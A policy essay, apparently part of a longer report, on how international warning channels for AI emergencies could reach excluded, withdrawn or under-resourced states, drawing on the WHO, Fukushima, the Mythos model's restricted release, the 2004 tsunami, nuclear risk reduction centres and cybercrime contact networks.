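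Taiwan still has some access to the alert system. Taiwan CDC lists its own contact point for the health regulations on its website, and the WHO has said that this office can write to headquarters and read the secure site where governments share news of outbreaks. But Asia Times reports that Taiwan's vice-president, Chen Chien-jen, told the Financial Times that none of Taiwan CDC's information had appeared on that site. If both accounts are right, Taiwan could read other countries' warnings there, but its exclusion left those countries without Taiwan's.

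Taiwan protected itself well with what little information it had. On the day of the email, its officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to screen passengers before they got off. But Taiwan had good laboratories and vivid memories of SARS, and a poorer territory outside the system might have read the same rumours and done nothing.

A UN hub for AI could easily repeat this arrangement, even though Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips and might be among the first to notice some kinds of fault. The hub could avoid this by registering offices instead of governments. FIRST, a worldwide association whose members are computer emergency teams, includes some from Taiwan. Beijing might object to the same approach in a UN body, but it already accepts Taiwan in APEC under the name Chinese Taipei.

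### The American departure from the WHO

President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO in January 2025, and the departure took effect a year later. But within a week of the order, a senior official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told staff to stop working with the WHO immediately. Contacts that officials had built over decades could therefore lapse while the country was still legally a member.

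American officials can still read the WHO's public bulletins, and outbreaks abroad are rarely secret for long. It is less clear how much they still receive of the WHO's confidential reports to governments, which often contain the earliest information. The United States has begun to build its own sources by signing health agreements with individual governments, starting with Kenya in December 2025. These agreements may work well for the countries that sign them, but the next dangerous virus may appear in a country that hasn't signed one.

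Other countries also have reason to worry about what information the United States will share. The health regulations can bind states outside the WHO, as they do Liechtenstein and the Holy See, so a government could leave the organisation and keep its duty to report outbreaks. The US government's rejection of the latest amendments to the regulations in July 2025 suggests it has little interest in doing so. American scientists and journalists still publish, so a large outbreak there would not stay hidden. Other countries are more likely to lose early discussion of unusual cases and an American official who is obliged to answer their questions.

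The day after the US withdrawal from the WHO took effect, California announced that it had joined the organization's outbreak response network, which accepts institutions as well as countries.

An AI convention could prepare for withdrawals by putting the duty to alert in a separate agreement that a government could stay in after quitting the organisation that runs the hub. It could also require a departing state to keep its contact point open during the notice period. A determined president could ignore both provisions, but officials who wanted to keep talking would have a legal reason to do so.

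### The release of water at Fukushima

Three weeks after the Fukushima accident, the plant's operator, TEPCO, ran out of room for highly radioactive water and decided to make space by emptying tanks of much less contaminated water into the Pacific. The IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update* (2011) gives the planned amount as 11,500 tonnes. The discharge began on the evening of 4 April and ended on 10 April, after 10,393 tons, according to *TEPCO discharges less radioactive water than planned*.

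This is a good test of late notice because the release was deliberate. Japanese officials approved the discharge, so unlike in an accident, they controlled its timing and could have told other countries first.

Accounts differ on whether Japan warned other governments before TEPCO released radioactive water from Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Japan's foreign minister said that the government had briefed foreign diplomats in Tokyo hours before the release began (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, *Japan defends radioactive water disposal, vows to fully inform world*, 2011). *Japan to improve notification to foreign governments on nuke crisis* (Mainichi Japan, 2011) reports that Japan explained the plan to other countries about an hour after TEPCO told the government of it. Seoul complained that it had received no warning. A South Korean official recalled Japanese diplomats saying that Korea was the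 first country they informed after the release (Ser and Moon, *Japan contrite over water dump*, 2011). China also protested about the lack of warning (Maclean's, *Fukushima Daiichi water only lightly contaminated*).

These accounts might be consistent if a diplomat heard about the plan at a general briefing but the ministry in Seoul got no message of its own. In that case, Japan would technically have told South Korea, but nobody there with the power to respond would have known in time.

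Yukio Edano, the chief cabinet secretary, said Japan had contacted the IAEA and not individual neighbours because the plant was on the Pacific coast. The government also said it had complied with the nuclear convention, because the water would not threaten anyone's health. This reading was defensible, but, as in the later ruthenium case, the state responsible for the release also judged its importance.

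It is harder to establish whether the United States knew in advance. Japan denied telling Washington beforehand, but suggested that American scientists at the plant might have passed on the news. The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press briefing at the Prime Minister’s Office* (2011) quotes a Japanese nuclear official as saying on 6 April that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff were in Japan and that "we are sharing almost all information" with them. South Korea, the closest neighbour, had to rely on ordinary diplomacy.

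A month later, a Japanese playwright who advised the Cabinet reportedly made a stronger claim, telling a lecture audience in Seoul that the release had followed a "strong request" from the United States (*Release of radioactive water made at request of U.S*, 2011). The report relies on one attendee's account, which is not enough to establish that Washington knew beforehand.

If the Americans did hear early, it was probably because their own people were present. A rule on onward notification would not have covered such a conversation, because nobody sent an alert. Allied AI institutes that exchange staff could have the same advantage, and an expert on secondment might learn of a lockout informally while D waited for a formal notice. The remedy is to count the notification deadline from when A's government decides on a step that may affect others, so that the hub's notice doesn't depend on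 when A's diplomats first contact somebody.

Favouritism doesn't explain everything. Edano also said that the government had failed to explain the plan fully to its own ministries and had not prepared enough to inform people (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary*, 2011). He told officials to take extra care to inform South Korea, Russia and China in future.

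Even a close ally could know about Japan's release of contaminated water and lack the facts it needed. After the discharge had started, the US Navy, whose ships make drinking water from the sea, had to ask Japan for the schedule, the spread of the water and the concentration of radioactive substances, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *U.S. Navy 'sought N-plant water discharge details'* (2011). Without such details, captains couldn't steer around the contaminated water, even if they knew about the discharge.

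### Who got to use Claude Mythos Preview

In AI, too, people have heard about a danger without getting the means to deal with it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) quotes the company as writing that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Anthropic offered the model to selected organisations so they could find and repair their own weaknesses first. The early partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase.

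That day, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called bank executives to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* describes this as a private briefing for the heads of five banks whose failure could endanger the financial system.

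*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 200 organisations, including the US government, eventually got the preview. But not every part of the government had access. The Federal Reserve had helped to raise the alarm, yet it went without the model for at least three months, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Other institutions spent that time repairing their systems. The Federal Reserve declined to comment, and by late July it was still unclear whether it had gained access.

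*Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May the Federal Reserve and another regulator paused some cybersecurity examinations of the largest banks. This gave the banks time to strengthen their defences while they and the regulators tested the new technology. The report may not contradict the account of the Federal Reserve's long wait, because regulators can test one model while they wait for another. The wait still left the Federal Reserve supervising companies that knew more than it did about the danger it had warned them about.

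Foreign users had less secure access. The US order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to shut down its newer models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, was an export control directive, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). Constantin reports that the directive required Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Two American companies, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the earlier preview, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not. When the US government relented two weeks later, more than 100 "trusted" US companies and institutions got Mythos 5 first, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026).

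Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said many companies had been using the preview to find weaknesses and test their defences, and the suspension cut that work short (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*). By the end of November, Anthropic was offering a later version, Mythos 5.2, to verified security teams in the US public sector through AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud for American government work (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026)).

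Anthropic controlled the model and chose the date, and no attack was under way, so this was not an emergency alert. Because the announcement was public, every government could learn on the same day that such a model existed. Moscow gave no such notice in 1986. A finance ministry in D could read the news as soon as the Treasury did, but it couldn't use the model to find which flaws in its own payment system needed repair.

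Giving a state access to a hacking tool is also a much bigger step than warning it. Anthropic had good reason to limit the number of people who could misuse Mythos, and a government that would never give D such a model might still phone D about a fault. The list of early users is therefore a poor guide to whom Washington would call in an emergency. D may even have gained from the restriction, because when a company like Amazon repairs its software, its foreign customers get the repair too.

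The case is better evidence about who can turn a warning into protection. Large companies invited early could start work at once, while a central bank had to wait, and in June nationality began to determine who could continue. An AI alert that told D only to "review its defences" would leave it in the same position as a bank that heard about Mythos on the radio. The hub could help by collecting what the early users learn. It would need to share only which products need repairs and in what order, not the model itself.

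### Countries with nobody to take the call

On 26 December 2004, scientists at a warning centre in Hawaii detected the earthquake off Sumatra that caused the Indian Ocean tsunami. They sent their first bulletin to Pacific countries within about 15 minutes. But the Indian Ocean had no warning system, and the scientists had no list of officials to call in most of the countries around it. The waves took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka and around seven to reach Somalia, where they still killed hundreds of people. There was time for a warning, but few governments had an office to receive it or a way to clear the beaches.

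Many countries would be in a similar position in an AI emergency. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications, found in its 2024 index that 139 of the 194 countries it assessed had an active national computer emergency team, which left 55 without one. The UN's directory of government contacts for cyber incidents opened in 2024 and had entries from more than 100 states by 2025, but dozens of members still had no listed contact.

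These counts probably make countries look readier than they are. A team that is active on weekdays may have nobody on duty at 4 a.m. on a Saturday, and a directory can list someone who changed jobs last year. Most of these offices deal with viruses and stolen data, and may not know what a hospital's AI agent does or who could disconnect it.

Better-resourced countries have gaps too. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries from public documents up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment also found clear weaknesses in emergency response, exercises and cross-border information exchange. The 24 are not a random sample, and governments may have unpublished procedures. But countries outside the sample, many of them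 poorer, are unlikely to be better prepared.

### Relays, shared offices and plain advice

The tsunami warning system that Indian Ocean countries built after 2004 offers a model for regional relays. Australia, India and Indonesia each monitor the whole ocean and send threat information to the other countries. A country with few seismologists therefore gets expert forecasts, while its own officials still decide whether to evacuate a coast.

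In an AI emergency, relays could phone the contact points that did not acknowledge the hub's first message. Even if no country acknowledged it, the hub could call ten relays, and each relay could call up to 20 countries. At ten minutes a call, this would take about five hours, instead of the 32 hours that one office would need. Relay staff would also be more likely to speak the contact's language and know whom to ask for.

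Relays bring a political risk, because a country might not trust the neighbour that hosts one, or the host might hold back an alert that would embarrass it. It would be safer for the hub to write to every contact point directly and have the relay follow up by phone. D would then still get the message if its relay failed.

A shared duty office would make answering notifications more affordable for small states. Keeping one desk staffed at all hours takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five full-time people after allowing for holidays and illness. Ten island states would need 50 people to staff a desk each, but a shared office with two people always on duty would need only ten, and they would get more practice.

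However, an officer in a shared office in Barbados couldn't order a hospital in Saint Lucia to switch anything off. Each government would still need an official in its own country who has that authority and can be reached by phone at night. The governments could approve some steps in advance, such as blocking a faulty update until morning, so that the shared office could take them without waking anyone. More drastic steps, such as disconnecting an agent that controls medicine orders, should wait for someone who knows the hospital. Paying for this capacity would be a sensible use of the investment that the Bridgetown Call to Action asks for.

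Plain advice is the easiest help to provide. In the hospital case, A tells D in its notice to disconnect the agent and not to install the update. That is enough for an engineer, but a nurse in charge at night may not know whether her hospital has the agent, because it came as part of a larger software package. A version for non-specialists would list the names hospitals buy the product under and explain how to check whether it is running. It would also cover what else will stop working when staff switch it off, what to use in the meantime, and how to tell when it is safe to switch it back on.

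Specialists tend to leave out steps that seem obvious to them, so the hub should test its standard messages on hospital managers and port officials before an emergency. It could write and translate most of the wording in advance. Simple instructions can still go wrong. For example, telling every hospital to disconnect "all AI tools" could do more harm than the lockout.

If money is short, advice that non-specialists can follow should be funded first, because it helps hospitals in rich countries as well as poor ones. Shared offices should be next, for groups of small states that already work together. Neither measure would get Taiwan onto the hub's list or bring back a government that has withdrawn.

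## Whether small channels grow into wide ones

D might eventually get faster warnings if other governments opened their channels to it. Supporters of starting small expect this because two governments can settle definitions, equipment and procedures fairly quickly, and others can then join something that already works. Critics expect the first members to lose interest in expanding. Once A and B can warn each other, admitting D brings them more calls to answer and one more place where a secret could leak. The IAPS proposal to permit broader participation "as conditions allow" would fit either outcome.

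Research on cooperation gives each side some support. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups find it easier to provide something that benefits everyone, because each member's share of the benefit is large enough to justify its contribution. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that states can achieve deeper cooperation if the most willing states begin and admit others later. But Daniel Drezner argued in 2009 that overlapping institutions favour powerful states, which can choose whichever forum suits them. Together these arguments suggest that a small channel's growth depends on whether newcomers have something its members need.

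### The nuclear centres of 1987

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are often cited as a small channel that grew. On 15 September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set them up, and they exchanged the first message on 22 March 1988, according to the US State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). Each government has one centre, staffed at all hours.

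Two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, had proposed centres that would also discuss nuclear doctrine and help manage incidents. Gottemoeller and Zhukov explain in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023) that the negotiators settled for the narrower job of carrying notices the United States and the Soviet Union owed each other under other agreements. By the end of 1988 the centres had exchanged 1,800 messages, almost all of them about a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

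The American centre then took on other work. In November 1991 it joined the network that members of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) use to tell one another about their forces and exercises. That network now has about 150 stations in the capitals of almost all 57 states, and also carries cyber notices, according to the OSCE's *Communications Network*. The centre added notices about chemical weapons in 1997 and about missile launches under the Hague Code of Conduct in 2010. By 2023 it served 13 agreements and exchanged messages with more than 50 partners besides Russia.

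By 2022 the centre's work had moved beyond Washington and Moscow. That year it handled 2,073 notices under New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the two, and 2,875 under four agreements with many members, according to figures Gottemoeller and Zhukov obtained from the centre's director.

The office grew, but the line to Moscow still connects only two governments. Other governments became involved through separately negotiated treaties, and Washington gave the new work to staff who already knew how to do it. An AI line between A and B could likewise give A a well-trained duty office, which would be useful if states ever created a hub. But the line would not give D a warning until someone wrote an agreement requiring one.

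In January 1995, almost seven years after the centres opened, Norway, a third country, launched a research rocket. It had told Russia's foreign ministry in advance, but the notice never reached the staff of Russia's early-warning system. They detected the rocket, and President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the cases used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the notice would have reached the right people if Norway's procedure had included the Russian centre.

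Hotlines have spread mainly through imitation. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 set up between 1963 and 2024, each connecting two parties. Disarmament proposals before UN bodies in 1961 and 1962 included a slightly wider version of the original hotline, a direct link that would also have reached the UN Secretary-General. When those talks stalled, Washington and Moscow negotiated privately and built a line for themselves.

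Missile-launch notices have followed a similar pattern. Russia has exchanged them with the United States since 1988 and with China under a 2009 agreement, but nobody has merged the two arrangements. Alberque and colleagues think Russia would almost certainly reject a three-way agreement unless Britain and France took part. Sharing a member is therefore not enough to turn two channels into one system.

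### The centre that never opened

Washington and Moscow designed their next project with other countries in mind. In June 2000 they agreed to build a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would work side by side and compare the launches their warning systems detected. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) lists a possible multilateral exchange of launch notices among the centre's purposes.

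In December 2000 the two governments signed a second agreement, to give notice before and after launches. The planned system had room for 200 users, and both foreign ministers spoke of bringing in other states, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-Russia MOU on Missile Launches* (2000).

The centre never opened. The governments disagreed about taxes and about who would be liable for damage, and Russia also objected to American missile defences in Europe. By early 2008 the Russian government had released the site for another purpose, as Arms Control Today's *Russia Halts Missile Launch Notices* reports.

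This failure also held up the Hague Code, a much wider voluntary agreement whose members promise to announce missile and space launches in advance. Members of a missile export control group that grew out of the G7 drafted the code between 1999 and 2001. It took effect in November 2002 with 93 states, according to *Origins of the Code* (2022).

Bolton (2002), then the State Department's senior arms control official, told the conference launching the code, in *International Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, that the United States would base its notices under the code on the planned US-Russian system. He hoped that all the members might eventually use that system. By mid-2003, work on the code's own notices was on hold until the US-Russian system was running, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Meet to Present Progress in Ballistic Missile Reduction*.

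Russia began sending notices under the code in 2004 but stopped in January 2008, partly because other members were not sending any. The United States, which had never sent one, agreed to start in May 2010 in the hope that Russia would resume, as The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches* reports. The first American notice, about a space shuttle, went out on 13 May, nearly seven and a half years after the code took effect. The United States didn't need a joint centre for this, because its staff emailed notices to the code's contact office in Vienna, according to the US State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*.

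Throughout those years, Washington and Moscow continued to notify each other of long-range missile launches under their 1988 agreement, so they could let the wider scheme wait, as critics of small channels would predict. The case does not show that the old agreement caused the delay, because the quarrel over missile defence might have held up the wider scheme's notices anyway.

The Hague Code has since grown to 145 members, but China, Pakistan and North Korea have not joined. Chinese officials object that established missile powers wrote most of it, and they would rather discuss the subject at the UN, where every state has a formal voice.

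In July 2026 China tested a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific after notifying several countries. The United States complained that its notice came only a few hours before the launch and contained too little detail. On 11 August, in the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), the United States and forty other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches. China's ambassador dismissed the call as political and said his country's earlier notices had been voluntary and did not bind it.

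A voluntary practice may therefore not become a duty. The code also suggests that the choice of founding members matters. If allies drafted an AI scheme without China, more than a hundred countries might join while China, one of the two countries with the most advanced models, stayed out.

### Police contacts and the UN directory

A network of police contacts has spread further, and its first members had a clear reason to want newcomers. In 1997 the justice and interior ministers of the G8, which was the G7 plus Russia, wanted investigators to be able to reach a cybercrime specialist abroad at any hour, because computer records can disappear before a formal request arrives. The resulting network was essentially a directory of experts and had about 18 members by 2001, according to Kirk (2006), in *Cooperation in fighting cybercrime*.

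The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2001, turned this informal practice into a duty. Article 35 requires each party to have a contact point available at all hours, with trained and equipped staff. The Council of Europe, which runs the convention, says the article is based largely on the G8's experience. By January 2026 the convention had 81 parties, and another 14 states had been invited to join.

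Eurojust's *24/7 points of contact under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention* (2024) explains that the contacts mainly ask one another to preserve data until a court can obtain it. This gives existing members a reason to welcome small and distant countries. If a detective in Paris needs a record from a server in Vanuatu, another contact in France can't replace one in Vanuatu. Vanuatu was among the network's newest members in late 2025, along with São Tomé and Príncipe and New Zealand, according to the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025).

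The network still isn't universal. Russia belonged to the G8 but never joined the Budapest Convention. It pressed instead for a UN cybercrime treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 with its own round-the-clock network. A small group's design can therefore spread to the whole UN even when a rival rejects the first agreement to include it. But this took 27 years, which is a long time for D to wait.

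The UN's directory of contacts for cyber incidents was meant for every member state from the start. States agreed on its design in 2023, and it has filled up much faster than the Budapest Convention grew, but it is also easier to join. A government can join the directory by supplying names and contact details, whereas a party to the convention may have to rewrite its criminal law. The UN's negotiators also had smaller models to copy, such as the 2013 agreement among OSCE members to name contact points for cyber incidents.

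### What the cases that grew had in common

| Arrangement | At the start | Later | What it carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | 2 states, 1988 | US centre had over 50 other partners by 2023 | Arms control notices |
| G8 cybercrime contacts | 8 states, 1997 | Over 50 members; separate duty for 81 Budapest parties by 2026 | Requests to preserve data |
| Joint Data Exchange Center | 2 states, agreed 2000 | Never opened | Planned: data on missile launches |
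| Hague Code | 93 states, 2002, after drafting in a smaller group | 145 states by 2026 | Annual reports and launch notices |
| UN cyber directory | Open to all members, 2024 | Over 100 states by 2025 | Contact details |

The nuclear centres and the police contacts both carried ordinary messages from early on, so their staff had work to do between crises. In both cases, a separate treaty gave the wider group its own duties. To join, another country only had to staff an office and learn an agreed procedure.

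The Joint Data Exchange Center had plenty of spare capacity and a written aim of including others, but it never provided a service that anyone could join. It was also more intrusive, since each side would have shared data from its own warning system. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest launch-notice agreements between two states last longer than broad ones. That is a good argument for starting small, but a channel can last for decades without admitting anyone else, as the 1988 agreement has.

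These cases don't show how often small channels grow. Four of the five began in a small group, and three of those four grew in some sense. Even if the four were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of small channels that grow would run from about 19% to 99%. They aren't a random sample, because historians are more likely to write about an office that handled thousands of messages than about a line that two governments quietly stopped using.

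A channel could connect several rivals from the beginning instead of growing to include them. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, proposes this in a project called CATALINK. IST's *Use-Cases of Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications* (2024) describes it as an internationally driven, secure and resilient system that could help to avert catastrophes between adversaries. It is intended to let leaders of nuclear-armed states reach one another if ordinary networks fail.

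Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest a more gradual route. Britain, France and China would set up centres like the American and Russian ones. The five governments would first explain their existing message formats to one another, then agree on launch notices and finally build a common platform. Outside experts, such as those behind CATALINK, could advise on the equipment.

A resilient link would be valuable if an AI incident had disabled the telephone network. But better equipment would not have settled the arguments over taxes and missile defence that stopped the Moscow centre. A line for nuclear powers would also exclude D unless those powers agreed to pass warnings on to it.

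### Terms that would let an AI channel grow

Washington and Beijing have not published the terms of their AI channel, so they may still be able to include terms that make it easier to expand. Washington opposes global AI rules, so it is unlikely to promise that every state can join, but more modest terms would have a better chance.

The delay to the Hague Code suggests that the agreement should state that neither government will postpone joining or using a wider alert system because the bilateral channel is unfinished. This term would place almost no burden on the two governments. Without it, a dispute about where to put the equipment could again delay notices that officials could send by email.

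Each government should also remain free to share its own information. The memorandum on the Moscow centre barred either side from passing the other's information to a third state without written consent. An AI agreement could keep that rule while confirming that a government may tell anyone about a fault in its own product, even after telling the other side.

A common message format would make it easier for others to join later. The Moscow centre's reports had seven items, including the time and place of a launch, the type of missile and the expected area of impact. Washington and Beijing could publish a similarly short form for AI incidents without releasing any real incident data, and other governments could start using it among themselves. Gottemoeller and Zhukov point out that agreed formats also amount to approval in advance. Staff can send a routine notice without waiting to reach a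 superior.

An observer role would let countries practise before they joined. According to the Council of Europe, states preparing to join the Budapest Convention, including Singapore, South Korea and Thailand, attended a 2024 meeting of its contact points to learn how the work was done. Observers of an AI channel could take part in line tests and drills. Ideally, they would also receive the short notice in a real emergency, since drills alone would not warn D's hospitals that a fault was spreading.

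The agreement should set a date for reviewing its membership, perhaps two years after the channel opens. At the review, the governments could look at which countries the incidents had affected and which of those had been told too late. But two governments can hold a review and change nothing, so what happens to membership by default if they don't act matters more than the date.

Suppose each government would independently object to an applicant 30% of the time. If both must approve, 49% of applicants get in (0.7²). If applicants that have passed their line tests get in unless both governments object, 91% get in (1 − 0.3²). Neither government is likely to give up its veto over full members, who would hear what the two tell each other in private. Both might accept the looser rule for observers, who would see only the short notices and the drills.
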